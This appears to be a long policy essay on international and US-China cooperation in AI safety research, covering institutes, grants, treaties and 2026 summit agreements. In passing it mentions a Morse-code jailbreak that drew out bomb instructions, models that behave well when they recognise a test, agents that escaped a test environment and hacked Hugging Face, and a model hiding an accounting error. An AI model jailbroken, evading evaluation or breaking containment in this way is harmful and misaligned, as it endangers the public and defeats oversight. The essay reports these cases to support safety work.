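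Verification suits joint research because it confirms a claim that someone has already made. Suppose two countries promised to use no more than 10²⁶ operations to train any one model. (The limit and the figures are invented.) One of them declares a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together the chips can do 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they would need 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, to reach the limit. Inspectors who counted the chips would know, without seeing a model, that the site could not have broken the promise in its first three months. After that they would need trustworthy records of what the chips had been doing. Researchers are working on hardware that could produce such records, and the two countries could work on this sort of problem together.

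The two countries also have a positive reason to do this work jointly, because neither would trust a device that the other had designed alone. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites to compare their methods. The experiment helped both governments ratify a treaty they had signed in 1974.

Verification still carries some risk. Inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, and engineers designing a monitoring device might have to explain how their country's chips work. A partner could also hide a way to fake compliance in the device. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws, which should make such tricks easier to catch.

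Protocols are written procedures and best practices, such as rules for reporting incidents, standards for protecting model weights, or the safety frameworks in which companies say how they will handle severe risks. Writing them mostly means organising what everyone already knows, and doesn't require giving a rival access to an AI system. Both sides also have existing work to build on. Several Western companies have published safety frameworks, and leading Chinese developers have signed voluntary safety commitments released by a think tank under China's industry ministry.

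The drawback is that governments and companies often push for standards that favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues accuse some Chinese participants of doing this in telecommunications, though they call such misuse the exception. Agreeing on protocols is also more like diplomacy than laboratory work, and it might do a lot of good without producing much new science.

Infrastructure means the computers and software that researchers share. A computing cluster for safety experiments could also train a harmful model, and a partner could tamper with the cluster. Software for running tests poses less risk, and countries already share some of it. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used tools from Britain and Singapore in a pilot exercise.

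Evaluations are difficult for the reasons already given, and joint testing may require giving a rival access to unreleased models. But the difficulty depends largely on the subject. Chinese and American researchers could measure how often models make false statements in Mandarin and English without revealing anything about weapons. They could also study why the same test gives different results in different laboratories.

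This ranking poses a problem for the AI Safety Project that Ho and colleagues proposed. Much of the project's work would be testing frontier models on shared computers, which falls mainly under the two categories that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder for rivals to work on together. If China joined at the start, the project would probably have to begin with verification tools and common procedures, and leave the most revealing tests to national institutes.

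### What scientists agreed in Singapore

Chinese and American researchers have already drawn up a shared list of problems. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries, held in Singapore on 26 April 2025. The planning committee included Dawn Song and Stuart Russell from the University of California, Berkeley, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Yoshua Bengio. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta took part, as did researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Singapore sent people from their safety institutes.

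Everyone contributed as an individual, so the document commits no government or company to anything. No listed contributor is from a US federal agency. Chinese companies were largely missing too, but the 2026 edition has contributors from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei.

The 2025 document sorts safety research into assessment, development and control. One of its examples is a model that gave instructions for building bombs when users asked in Morse code. People discovered this fault only after the model's release. Research on assessment might have found it earlier. Research on development would look for ways to train a model without the fault, and research on control would help the company notice and stop people exploiting it. The 2026 edition adds a fourth group, societal resilience, for research on how hospitals, banks and other institutions can cope when the first three fail.

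Song and colleagues also point out "areas of mutual interest", where a company or country would benefit from sharing what it knows even with competitors. Their comparison is with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for every order but share information about accidents. In AI, the areas include:

- thresholds for deciding when a risk has become unacceptable
- warnings that a new system could help criminals around the world
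- records of serious incidents
- lessons about which safety procedures work inside companies
- some methods of verification.

They make an exception for techniques that draw more dangerous abilities out of a model, because those techniques could be too sensitive to share. The 2026 edition adds common protocols for AI agents, and hardware that lets a country prove it is keeping an agreement without revealing how its models work.

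The list is close to the one from Bucknall and colleagues, but the two documents don't independently confirm each other, because Song and colleagues cite the Bucknall paper for the idea and several people, including Bengio, worked on both. The Singapore document is better evidence of what scientists from both countries are willing to endorse publicly.

Some American and Chinese researchers work on AI safety together. Bucknall and colleagues report that China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers, and was still ahead in 2022, the last full year in their data. Most American papers in the field had no foreign co-author. The joint papers come from small teams that publish openly and haven't needed approval from an international summit.

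### The case for a joint laboratory

Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, and Peter Salib, a law professor in Houston, want something much bigger. They think the AI race between the United States and China could start a war. If one country were about to gain an overwhelming military advantage from AI, the other might attack while it still could. The race also gives both countries a reason to spend less on safety, because caution might make them lose the lead.

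Goldstein and Salib argue that limiting the weapons, the usual remedy for an arms race, won't work for AI. A country that gives up missiles can spend the money on schools, but a country that gives up advanced AI also loses new medicines and economic growth. Unlike missiles, though, AI models cost almost nothing to copy. If the leading country gave its best model to its rival, neither would be ahead.

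Neither side would believe such a promise, since the leader could hand over an inferior version and keep the better one. So Goldstein and Salib propose that the two governments jointly own the best AI laboratory in the world. It would be formed by merging a leading company from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, which together would become "OpenSeek". The laboratory would hire the best researchers from both countries and receive both governments' AI investment. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would also divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, because a model is little use to a country that can't run many copies.

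The argument about incentives is good. Two countries that were sure of getting the same model at the same time would have much less reason to rush, and could delay a release that looked dangerous without either falling behind the other. But the laboratory has to stay ahead of everyone else, including companies in its own member countries. American technology companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and the US government would have to redirect or restrain much of that. Each country would also have to believe that the other wasn't secretly using what its scientists had learned at OpenSeek to build something better. The plan makes such cheating less attractive, but the countries would still need to check for it.

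OpenSeek would also be a laboratory for building frontier AI, with safety as one of its benefits. Governments that wanted only joint safety research could try a far smaller project, which has a Cold War precedent.

The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) opened in 1972 in Laxenburg, near Vienna, after about six years of negotiations between American and Soviet representatives. Its 12 founding members came from both sides of the Iron Curtain, and most were national academies or similar scientific bodies rather than governments. An American, Howard Raiffa, was the first director, and a Soviet official, Jermen Gvishiani, chaired the council. Scientists from both blocs used mathematical models to study problems their countries shared, such as energy, water and pollution, and avoided military research.

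IIASA's work on acid rain shows what joint research between rival states could achieve. Its researchers built a computer model that calculated how much of one country's sulphur pollution fell on another and where cuts would do the most good for the money. European governments from East and West later used it to negotiate a 1994 agreement on sulphur emissions. They trusted the numbers more readily because no single country had produced them.

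The arrangement also survived the Reagan administration's withdrawal of American government support in 1982, when relations with Moscow were bad and some officials worried about Soviet spying. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences took over the membership with private money, which would have been harder in a treaty organisation.

An AI institute modelled on IIASA might have academies as members, be based in a neutral country, and be required to publish everything. It could work on verification, incident data and the statistics of testing, using models that anyone can download. That would be cheap and fairly safe for both sides. But without access to the newest models, the institute couldn't study some of the most urgent questions, whereas IIASA's scientists could get most of what they needed from published data.

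### Why the two governments hold back

American export controls are the most obvious obstacle. They restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China to protect an American lead, so the US government would undermine its own policy if it supplied those chips to a joint laboratory. Splitting computing power equally, as Goldstein and Salib propose, would mean abandoning the policy. The controls also cover knowledge, and showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen can count as an export even inside the United States. Published research is generally exempt, which is a strong practical argument for an open institute like IIASA.

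Supporters and critics of cooperation can both cite Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, which opened in 1998. In 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that let developers everywhere train much deeper neural networks. The laboratory also helped China's own industry, and its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Americans who care about scientific progress will probably see the laboratory as a success, but those who care about keeping a lead over China may not.

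Mistrust also limits what officials think is possible. Before the leaders' May 2026 meeting in Beijing, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, said that talks were worthwhile but would be "a little bit limited" because the US and China still had to protect themselves from each other. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' says US, China could find AI common ground*, Sacks thought they might agree on cybersecurity standards, since neither wants criminals or terrorists to misuse AI. Shared standards would be a much narrower project than a joint laboratory, but they fit the advice to start with protocols.

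A harder problem is that neither government can reliably check whether the other is keeping a promise about AI. A country can hide a copy of a model on a few disks, and inspectors who count chips in a declared data centre learn nothing about an undeclared one. This is a serious objection to any treaty that limits AI, and to OpenSeek, which would fail if either country had a better model elsewhere. It matters much less for open research, because if Chinese scientists publish a method for detecting deception, American scientists can test it on their own models.

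Secrecy is a bigger problem for research that can't be done openly. Companies already hesitate to show their models to friendly testers, and both governments would worry about spies. A joint team studying whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon would need to discuss the details that each country most wants to keep from the other.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, and both governments published statements afterwards. According to the White House fact sheet, as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue to exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November. They also agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

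China's State Council published nearly the same text a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions. The main difference is that the American text says "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers for AI in general, while the Chinese text says "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. Such systems don't exist yet, so the officials who run the channel would have nothing to report if they took the American wording literally.

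The written commitments leave out most of the practical details. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the channel has no start date and that the governments haven't said which incidents would justify using it or what they would tell each other. The fact sheet doesn't name the agencies in charge either, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026).

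Officials were more specific in their spoken remarks. Before the summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about AI agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups, according to Arab 48. Xi said at the White House that AI must always remain under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

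Trump ruled out anything like a shared laboratory, at least for now. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and said the country would not slow down. Goldstein and Salib's plan asks the leading country to give up its lead in exchange for security, which a president who expects to stay ahead will see as a bad trade.

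Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. That statement is similar in spirit but doesn't mention weapons. Bessent also said that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

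In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version would cover far more, but so far it is based on an official's account of a conversation.

None of this is joint research. Bucknall and colleagues distinguish coordination, in which countries state common goals and pursue them separately, from collaboration, in which they do the work together. The September dialogue is coordination. A working incident channel would be a modest form of collaboration, but its purpose would be to calm a crisis. According to the Korea Times, the "next exchange" probably referred to the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen. If so, it would be a conversation between presidents with no scientific programme.

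The channel could still lead to some shared technical work. Before either government can use it, officials will have to decide what counts as an incident, how serious it must be, and what evidence to send. For example, if an AI agent from one country broke into a hospital's computers in the other, investigators would need compatible records to determine which model did it and whether a person told it to. Engineers from both countries could develop a common format for those records without exchanging model weights or chips.

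## Would networks, shared grants or international rules serve better?

Much of a joint laboratory's work might not require a shared building. Engineers in different countries can, for example, agree on a format for incident records while working apart. Governments have already linked their national institutes in a network and helped fund shared research grants. Some critics would prefer governments to work on international rules, because they think developers neglect safety for lack of pressure rather than knowledge.

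### A network of national institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 with institutes and offices from Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) lists four areas of work: research on the risks of advanced AI, common practices for testing it, shared ways to interpret the results, and help for countries with less expertise. Its promise in each area begins with "we plan" and includes "as appropriate" or "where appropriate".

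Before that, the institutes had made agreements in pairs, and connecting all ten members that way would take 45 agreements. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicted that a single network would save money by dividing up the research. It also predicted that common tests would help trade, since a company that has to prove its model safe in a different way in each of ten markets may give up on some of those markets. But it warned that cooperation takes time from the few government staff who understand the subject.

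The Network's most concrete work has been a series of joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, on Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta released for anyone to download. They tested its academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and how often it invented details when asked about a document. None of these tests covered a severe risk. The institutes mainly wanted to practise testing the same model together, and they found that small differences in method or in how a team set up the model to run efficiently could change the results.

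Suppose, for example, that a model solves a task on one attempt in five. An institute that allows one attempt will record a success rate of 20 per cent. An institute that allows five, and counts the task as solved if any of them works, will record 67 per cent (1 − 0.8⁵). A minister who saw only the two scores might think the institutes had tested different models.

Singapore led the second exercise, in February 2025. The institutes tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. People and another AI model graded the answers. Both the safeguards and the AI grader worked better in some languages than in others. The institutes concluded that translators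 need to adapt prompts to the local culture, because a literal translation can miss what makes a request dangerous.

In their third exercise, in July 2025, the institutes turned to AI agents. Britain led the tests of hacking ability, and Singapore led those on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The institutes used public test sets and focused on how to test agents well rather than on ranking the models.

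A network suits this kind of work. Few national institutes could find good testers for ten languages on their own, and members did not have to negotiate a treaty to work together. But the first two exercises used models that anyone could download, so they are poor evidence that members would share what they learn about an unreleased one.

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, explain why members might not share test results. A company may refuse to let one institute test its model if nine others will see the results, and results about cyberattacks can affect national security. They suggest that only institutes whose governments already share intelligence should exchange the most sensitive methods. All members could share software for running tests and definitions of what counts as an incident.

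The Network is also loosely organised. Just before its launch, Adan and colleagues found that it had no formal procedure for admitting members or making decisions, and described the Network as a gathering of separate bodies. They proposed a small secretariat, joint funding, and three tiers of membership in which only governments with established institutes would vote. The Network still has no common budget, so joint tests depend on what each institute can spare.

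The Network's membership has also changed. Germany and Italy signed its founding statement in Seoul in May 2024 but took part only through the EU, while Kenya joined without having signed. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, isn't on the published lists of participants in the second and third exercises. In December 2025 the members renamed the Network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the name as the American and British institutes had already done.

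China has never belonged to the Network. Chinese companies publish many of their models, so the Network can test those without China's help, but its members can't compare findings with the people who test them before release. Adan and colleagues suggest admitting Chinese university centres or individual scientists as associates or observers. They would have no vote and no automatic access to sensitive results, which might make the arrangement acceptable to the US government but unattractive to the Chinese government.

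### Grants across borders

Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays researchers to work on alignment wherever they are. It began in July 2025 with £15 million. By 20 February 2026 it had grown to £27 million and made its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A second round was due to open that summer. Researchers can also get computing power, and advice from the institute's scientists.

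The fund draws money from several countries without a treaty. Its backers include public bodies in Britain and Australia, a Canadian research institute, several charities and investors, and Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. If the first round had spent the whole £27 million, the average grant would have been £450,000. That is enough to pay a small team for a year or two but far too little to train a large model. At the exchange rate used earlier, the fund is worth about $35 million, which Anthropic spends on compute in roughly 17 hours.

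Grants avoid some of a central laboratory's problems. Researchers don't have to move to Geneva, and a company's best safety engineer can keep their job while a university group works on the theory. A funder can also support several competing ideas at once and stop paying for the ones that fail.

The fund's independence is less certain. OpenAI's contribution of £5.6 million is about a fifth of the total. The advisory board includes Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor who joined OpenAI's board in 2024, and a scientist from Google DeepMind. A fund with more than a dozen supporters protects independence better than a grant from one company, but a researcher who wants to show that OpenAI's methods don't work may still hesitate to apply. A grant also doesn't give researchers access to any company's unreleased models.

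Sixty separate projects could also stay separate, with no shared equipment and nobody paid to repeat the important experiments. *Building Big Science from the Bottom-Up*, an essay on AI safety research, suggests how small grants could lead to something larger. In what it calls top-down science, a government sets a narrow goal and gathers the scientists, as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. In bottom-up science, researchers need a telescope or accelerator that none of them can afford, so they ask governments together to fund it. The essay counts CERN as bottom-up.

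The essay recommends the bottom-up route for AI safety because researchers don't yet agree on the central problem. If a government picked the wrong goal, a large laboratory might spend years on it and miss a danger nobody had predicted. It therefore proposes starting with small collaborations, such as physicists, AI engineers and regulators examining one assumption in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use). Groups working on related problems would gradually join up.

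This is good advice about the research agenda, since priorities have been changing from year to year, but it is less helpful about speed. The essay argues that universities are unlikely to mobilise across disciplines at present. It also praises Britain's institute, which a government created from the top down, for leaving room for basic science. Scientists don't always support one another's big projects either. American physicists from other fields testified against the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant accelerator in Texas, because they feared it would take their funding. Its costs were also rising fast, and Congress cancelled it in 1993.

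Grants could at least help governments judge whether a laboratory is worth building. If 20 of the 60 teams asked for the same computing cluster, or for access to the same closed models, governments would know what to buy together.

### Is enforcement the real bottleneck?

Some campaigners for international rules call a CERN for AI a distraction. They think governments would most likely fund another laboratory that trains models some way behind the leaders, which would restrain nobody. They say merging the leading developers might help a great deal, but companies would resist fiercely, and any government able to force a merger could more simply force them to follow safety rules. So they want countries to agree on a few firm limits first, then set up an agency to check compliance.

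Recent accidents support part of this argument. The Business Times reports in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* that OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Keeping test computers off outside networks is an old and well-understood precaution, so no new research institute was needed to discover it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, regards recent incidents mainly as engineering failures rather than signs of a threat to humanity. Even if he is right, such failures are a reason to require better engineering.

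Other rules depend on research that nobody has finished. An inspector can check whether a computer has a network connection, but checking whether a model deceives people is much harder because the model may recognise the test and behave well. A law against releasing deceptive models would therefore give companies an incentive to pass whatever test the regulator has. Enforcement is the main obstacle for rules on containment and incident reporting, but for rules on deception and loss of control, inadequate tests are at least as big a problem.

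Kevin Frazier, an American law professor, argues in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024) that research should come first. He describes a cycle in which researchers study a technology's risks and turn their findings into recommendations, regulators act on them, and the new rules then provide funding for research into whatever remains unclear. The model is car safety in the United States. Insurers and officials collect accident reports, engineers design crash tests based on them, and regulators revise the standards for future cars. At the insurers' institute, a core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists designs and runs the tests.

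Frazier would start with research because it won't happen by itself. Once enough people use a dangerous product, someone gets hurt and legislators respond, whether or not they understand the cause. Research into risks rarely makes money, so it needs stable public funding. It also needs experts and freedom from political pressure. Frazier thinks an international body is more likely than a national one to have all of these, because members can pool their money, data and computing power.

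But Frazier thinks that body should be modeled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose experts regularly assess the state of climate science, rather than on CERN. CERN came out of unusual historical conditions and served a science very different from AI. An IPCC for AI would need less money, and researchers could stay where they are.

Since 2024 governments have largely taken this advice. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which endorses no particular policy. The UN's scientific panel published a brief on the loss of human control in September 2026, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026). These bodies help governments to work from the same facts. But they assess research that others have done, so they can't do much about facts that companies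 keep to themselves. The IPCC's history is also discouraging. Governments set it up in 1988, and global emissions kept rising for decades while it published its reports.

Past cases don't show clearly whether rules should come first. The United States introduced federal car safety standards in the late 1960s, about ten years before the government began publishing crash-test ratings, though engineers had studied crashes for much longer. International cooperation on nuclear weapons and the ozone layer, which people who want rules first like to cite, began before the main rules were agreed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, opened in 1957, 11 years before countries signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty that gave it much of its present work. The ozone convention of 1985 committed countries to research and set no limits on chemicals. The limits came in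 1987, before scientists had fully settled what was causing the hole over Antarctica, and governments tightened them as the evidence improved.

The ozone case is probably the best guide for AI. Governments could require containment and incident reports now, and add rules on deception when they have a test that works.

The civil rights group AlgorithmWatch objects that companies could carry on undisturbed during years of treaty negotiations, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, wants the EU and the United States to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking. He thinks the threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions would soon change companies' behaviour. Enforcing existing laws wouldn't require a new institution, but it would do little in countries that have no such laws or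 no power over the companies.

### The appeals of autumn 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do and on ways to enforce the ban. Its supporters included ten Nobel laureates. By early December 2026 governments had not reached such an agreement, but three appeals that autumn asked for parts of one.

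The appeal of 21 September was the broadest. The President of Finland lists 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission as its first signatories. They asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release, with enough access for independent evaluators, and asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that would, among other things, call countries together when AI reached certain levels of capability. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The UN secretary-general supported the idea. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories.

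On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries made a narrower request in their letter. They wanted the new body to set containment standards for models capable of cyberattacks and to keep a register of serious incidents that would eventually become public. Developers would at first keep such models disconnected from outside networks, under independent oversight. The scientists asked developers to adopt strict standards immediately, while governments worked on the institution. A month earlier, six large American companies had accepted voluntary safety measures in an accord with the White House, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026), and the scientists argued that voluntary promises weren't enough. A few days before the letter, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to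 deal with rogue AI systems.

A body with only two jobs would be easier to create, and both are fairly easy to check. The register would also help researchers. With records of how 50 models had escaped from their test environments, they could study the common causes, much as engineers study accident reports before designing a crash test.

The Paris Declaration of 9 November relies more on institutions that already exist. Under the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, companies will follow safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. Developers promised to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. The signatories will publish the less sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format in a public repository, and they see a role for the International Network in making results easier to compare. They also committed to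 sharing information about serious incidents and to early warning systems, both building on existing reporting arrangements. They left open whether this needs a new cooperation mechanism.

The French group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, as Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports. It contains no shared limits on risk, and the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. (Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies among the signatories. The Dutch government's list has nine of each, including Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone.)

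The requests therefore became easier to accept over the autumn, and the Paris Declaration was the first of the three to secure formal commitments from AI companies. Support among governments is also wider than any one list of signatories shows. Eight of the Network's ten founding members, all but South Korea and the United States, signed the September appeal at its launch or the Paris Declaration.

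The American government's absence matters most, and it was deliberate. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme of control. "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," he said, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. But The Business Times also quotes him suggesting that UN bodies should focus on sharing best practices so that countries can build their own abilities, which is close to a description of the Network. American policy in 2026 seems to leave room for joint tests and shared methods, but very little for inspectors.

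*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a way to make countries accept inspectors. An international agency would grow out of the Network in stages, from joint evaluations to common safeguards and eventually trial inspections of data centres. Countries that refused the safeguards could not import the most advanced chips. The plan could work because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers. By comparison, each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. But the plan needs the consent of the United States, which has the most power over chip exports and dislikes the plan more than any other government does.

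### What would work alongside a laboratory?

The table compares the three alternatives with a central laboratory that studies models without building frontier ones.

| | Time to start | Cost | Independence | Access to unreleased models | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 6 months from agreement to launch | Mostly staff time | Each institute answers to its own government | Through each member's own agreements | Ten founding members, without China |
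| Shared grants | 7 months from announcement to first grants | £27 million by February 2026 | Companies supply part of the money | None guaranteed | Eight countries in the first round |
| Binding rules | Usually years | Low for governments, higher for companies | Depends on the regulator | The law can require it | Countries that adopt the rules, and companies that sell there |
| Central laboratory | Years for a treaty, less with rented computers | Probably hundreds of millions a year | A treaty can protect it, but members control the budget | By agreement with companies | Members, plus anyone who uses published results |

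Rules can take years to come into effect. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Yet rules are the only option in the table that can give testers a right to see a model. If several large markets required developers to admit qualified testers, a laboratory could get access without depending on a company's goodwill. The American government could object, and a developer might still keep a model out of those markets, but the developer would then lose customers.

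A laboratory could easily work alongside the Network. It could design tests, hold the secret test questions and repeat important experiments, while national institutes ran the tests on new models under their own agreements with companies. Companies wouldn't have to send their models abroad, and if one country lost access, another would still run the test. The laboratory could also run the public repository promised in Paris, which will need permanent staff to keep the results comparable.

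Grants are just as compatible with a central laboratory, since CERN already relies on outside institutes for most of its experiments. The laboratory could reserve part of its budget for university teams and let them use its computers. A separate committee should choose the projects, because the laboratory's own scientists might favour work that resembles theirs.

Combining research with enforcement is harder. A company that would gladly lend an old model to scientists studying deception will be much less willing if the same scientists can have it fined. The IAEA offers a partial answer. Its inspectors collect samples at nuclear sites, and scientists analyse them at the agency's laboratories near Vienna or at approved laboratories in member countries. An AI agency could similarly run a small laboratory and send most technical work to national institutes, while researchers who needed companies'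 trust worked elsewhere.

Governments could test much of this before they negotiated a treaty. If each of the Network's ten founding members contributed £5 million a year, they would have £50 million a year, nearly twice the Alignment Project's fund in February 2026. That would pay for a secretariat, some shared computing and a team to repeat other people's experiments, but not for experiments that retrain a very large model many times. If members kept needing experiments like that, they would have a much better case for a central laboratory than the comparison with CERN.

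## What do governments and researchers mean by "AI safety"?

Researchers use the term "AI safety" in at least four ways. Governments have added meanings of their own, and since 2025 some have dropped the word "safety" while continuing much of the work.

### Any harm, or only catastrophe?

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) state the broadest meaning most clearly. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they count a project as AI safety research if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". The harms can be of any size, and either accidental or deliberate. Under this definition, the field includes research on biased software, privacy, pollution from data centres, terrorism and machines that escape human control.

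This meaning still leaves out much of AI ethics. Someone denied a loan may deserve an explanation even if it prevents no future mistakes. A project that uses AI to involve more citizens in politics aims to do good rather than avoid harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also leave out most questions about who may legitimately hold power, which take up much of AI diplomacy.

They think many researchers would accept the broad definition if asked, but use a narrower one in their work. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for example, begins with accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with risks to humanity's existence.

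David Dalrymple and colleagues used the narrow meaning in a 2024 paper on AI with mathematical safety guarantees. For them, the AI safety problem is that sufficiently advanced systems "may threaten the survival of the human species" or permanently take away people's control over their future. A laboratory that adopted this meaning would concentrate on the worst outcomes but have no reason to study a hospital program that misdiagnosed thousands of patients.

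The boundary is hard to draw because nobody knows which of today's faults will become dangerous in a more capable system. A model that hides an accounting error is a nuisance, but this behavior may also be early evidence that a more capable model would hide something worse, so a researcher who cares only about catastrophes has good reason to study it.

### Safe enough for what?

Engineers had a definition of safety long before AI safety became a concern. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) quote an international guide for people who write standards, which defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". No bridge or reactor is free of all risk, so someone has to decide how much is tolerable for a particular use. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, and want AI developers to meet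 the same test.

Engineers often express the answer as a number. Suppose a chemical tank would overflow dangerously once a year without an automatic valve, and regulators tolerate one overflow in 5,000 years. The valve can then fail at most once in every 5,000 times it has to close, or 0.02 per cent of the time. This limit falls in the second-strictest of four standard classes, which allows failure rates between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent. A chatbot that refused 98 of every 100 dangerous requests would fail 2 per cent of the time, which would put it in the loosest class.

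Someone has to choose the tolerable level of risk before the calculation can begin. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped invent this kind of analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to everyday risks people already accept. Starr thought that in a democracy engineers should measure a risk and let society decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West complain that governments have set no such limits for AI, so companies have chosen their own.

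They also object to how AI developers use engineering terms such as "safety case". A traditional safety case covers one system doing one job in one setting, but some AI developers use the term for arguments that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a number or describing a setting.

The complaint is fair, but the traditional method is difficult to apply to a general-purpose model. Regulators can certify an aircraft for particular flying conditions, while the same chatbot may fill in tax returns and answer chemistry questions. Certifying each use separately would work for a hospital buying a diagnostic tool, but it wouldn't help with someone who downloads a model to make a weapon. Khlaaf and West regard that as misuse, an old problem with many technologies, rather than a safety hazard in the engineering sense.

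### Accidents and attacks

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), computer scientists at Ohio State University, propose distinguishing safety from security by intent. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, they define safety as "the property of an AI system to avoid causing unintended harmful outcomes" and security as the ability to withstand deliberate attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations.

They illustrate the difference with the example of a message sent over a noisy line. The sender can attach a checksum, a short number calculated from the text. If static garbles a letter, the receiver will almost certainly calculate a different number and notice the error. But an enemy who alters the message can calculate a new checksum to match, so detecting deliberate changes requires a code that depends on a secret key.

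The chatbot that fails 2 per cent of the time has a similar weakness. That rate might be tolerable if people only asked dangerous questions by accident. But if each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 100 rewordings would have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

The distinction between safety and security is separate from the argument about catastrophes. If a very powerful system escaped control because its designers had given it the wrong goal, Lin and colleagues would call that a safety failure. They would say the same of medical software with a built-in bias, even if no hacker could get into it. A thief who copies a model's weights has exploited a security failure. Each kind of failure can also cause the other, as when a hacker takes over a self-driving car and crashes it.

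Some harms fit neither definition well. An employer might deliberately set hiring software to reject older applicants. This isn't a safety failure, because the harm is intended, and it isn't a security failure, because nobody has attacked the software. Lin and colleagues treat a user who tricks a model into ignoring its safeguards as a security matter. Their definitions are less helpful when a terrorist asks a plain question and the model answers it.

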